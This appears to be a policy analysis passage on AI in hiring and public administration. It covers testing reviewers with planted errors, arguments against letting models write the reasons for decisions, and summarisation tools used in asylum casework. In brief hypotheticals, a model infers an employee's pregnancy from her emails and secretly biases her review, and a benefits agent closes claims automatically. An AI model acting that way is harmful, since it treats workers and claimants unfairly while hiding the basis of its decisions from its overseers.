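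An employer can test reviewers by planting errors in their queue, for example by changing 14 years of experience to 4 in the assessment but not the résumé. If reviewers catch 22 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 55%, with a margin of error from about 40% to 69%. The employer must make sure that no planted error affects a real applicant. This test also gives "does not default to the system output" a practical meaning. A high rate of agreement can't do this, because reviewers should agree with the model when it is right.

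For an agent, the employer should plant the errors in the steps before the shortlist. It could remove a strong applicant from the search results and see whether anyone asks about the missing applicant. A reviewer who sees only the final eight names will almost certainly miss the omission, however careful she is.

### The argument for keeping generated reasons out

Pasquale and Malgieri (2024), in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, argue that agencies should exclude this kind of text from administrative decisions. They consider a hypothetical system that scores a benefits claim by how closely its words resemble those of past successful claims. A language model then writes the reasons for the result. Their argument has five steps:

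1. Administrative justice requires an agency to identify the grounds for its action in terms that a person can understand.
2. A complex score doesn't do this. It shows that a claim resembles other claims, not why the claimant qualifies or doesn't.
3. A language model works by predicting the next token, or piece of text, which is different from understanding a claim. It therefore can't reliably identify the grounds either.
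4. It instead produces a plausible imitation of the reasons officials gave in similar cases. A claimant who disputes those reasons may be disputing something that had no effect on the decision.
5. Agencies should therefore not use generated text to justify their decisions.

They add that the leading chatbots are opaque and potentially biased.

The step about next-token prediction is the weakest. Researchers can't infer how accurately a model picks out the relevant facts in a file from how it produces text, but they can test it. In Arunkumar's experiments, models that received the complete list of reasons for a refusal usually explained it well enough for the applicant to reverse it.

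An experienced judge who received just the claimant's file and a score could only guess how the formula had produced that score. Her explanation might be excellent legal reasoning and still be wrong about what the formula did. The same is true of a language model given the same information, however capable it is.

This version of the argument supports a narrower ban that applies only to having a model invent reasons for another system's result. A model could still explain a decision from the rules that produced it, or find evidence for an official who then decides and writes the reasons herself.

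An earlier draft of the article makes a separate objection to letting a model write the reasons for a decision, even when an official has made it. Pasquale and Malgieri point out that judges sometimes change their minds while writing, because they look up the statute and find that it doesn't support them. A good drafting tool can suppress such doubts by supplying arguments for the judge's first view. On this account, better models make the problem worse. The argument is plausible, but they support it with an example rather than an experiment.

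### Faster help for the neediest

Pasquale and Malgieri would still allow automated scoring in a parallel process that grants benefits quickly. The US Social Security Administration already uses text-matching software to find and speed up applications that name certain grave illnesses, such as an aggressive brain cancer. More advanced software could recognise other urgent claims. In the draft, they propose that the agency should not have to write individual reasons for the claims such a system grants, as long as it audits the system. They would never let automation deny a claim that meets a very low threshold of plausibility.

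The exception rests on the idea that nobody can rationally contest receiving a benefit. That may be true of the recipient, but other claimants may have an interest in the decision. Suppose 120 claims arrive each week and the software moves 30 to the front of the queue. If staff still decide all 120, the other 90 claimants wait longer. If the software grants the 30 outright, staff have more time for the other 90, but some of those grants will be mistakes. Pasquale and Malgieri acknowledge that a system might, for example, grant disability benefits to someone whose job makes them ineligible.

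Software that picks out cases resembling past successes may also favour people whose doctors and lawyers know the usual phrases. Someone with a rare illness or a poorly written file would stay in the slow queue. The agency should audit who is left out of the fast process as well as who gets through it.

The exception doesn't transfer well to hiring. An employer with six interview slots can't give one to the clerk without refusing someone else, whereas granting a benefit to one eligible person doesn't make another ineligible.

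### The case for supervised use

Officials working without AI also make mistakes. Pasquale and Malgieri cite a study of 1,041,383 US disability claims, of which 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end. About 39% of the people who eventually got benefits were therefore refused at first. Some of them may have become sicker or found better evidence before their appeal, so not every early refusal was an error. But the delay alone is serious, since thousands of people die while waiting for a decision.

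Officials often give poor reasons too, and banning these tools would leave a tired caseworker to find one important sentence in a 50-page transcript without help. The fair comparison is between officials with a tool and officials without it. A tool that makes some errors can still improve decisions if it helps officials find more facts than it causes them to miss.

A ban would also add to caseworkers' workload. Illingworth gives an average of 17,515 asylum cases a month. If a summary saved 23 minutes on every case, withdrawing the tool would add about 6,700 hours of work each month, or roughly 45 full-time caseworkers. This is an upper estimate, and caseworkers may have needed to spend some of the saved time reading. The national figures don't show an obvious benefit from the tool either. Open Rights Group found that initial decisions per month had fallen by about 42% since April compared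 with the same period in 2025, although many other things could explain that.

Supervised use is most defensible when the official can check the output quickly. The Home Office's other asylum tool searches its country policy documents, and caseworkers then have to open the full document. In the pilot, it saved an average of 37 minutes per case, and users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries. A caseworker can check one of its answers against a single policy note, but to check that a summary has left nothing out, she would have to read the whole transcript, which defeats much of the purpose of having a summary.

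The fact that people also err is only a partial defence of the tool, because different officials make different mistakes and a claimant's lawyer can question the one who decided. If a prompt leads a model to leave out threats that claimants mention only briefly, the same omission can recur in thousands of files. An agency that uses the tool therefore needs to check far more than 203 summaries in four months, which Open Rights Group estimates was about 0.3% of the total.

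### Narrower bans and their gaps

Legislatures have mostly banned particular uses of AI instead of excluding generated text. California's SB 947 prohibits employers from using an automated system to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or disability. It also prohibits them from punishing a worker because an automated system predicted that the worker would exercise a legal right. Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS.

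Bans on particular uses are often hard to enforce. A model may infer from an employee's emails that she is pregnant and write a less favorable review of her work because of it, without ever mentioning the pregnancy. The employer would be using the system in a prohibited way without knowing it. A doctor who reads a model's summary before making a diagnosis is still exercising her own judgment, so a ban on replacing that judgment doesn't cover what the summary leaves out.

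A ban on generated reasons would also miss most of what agents do. Suppose a benefits agency's agent asks a claimant for a bank statement, waits 48 hours and closes the claim. The ban would not apply because the agent generated no reasons. The broader rule in Pasquale and Malgieri's draft, that automation should never deny a plausible claim, would cover this case if closing a file counts as a denial. But their argument depends on the duties a government owes its citizens, and a private employer owes the payroll clerk no general duty of due process.
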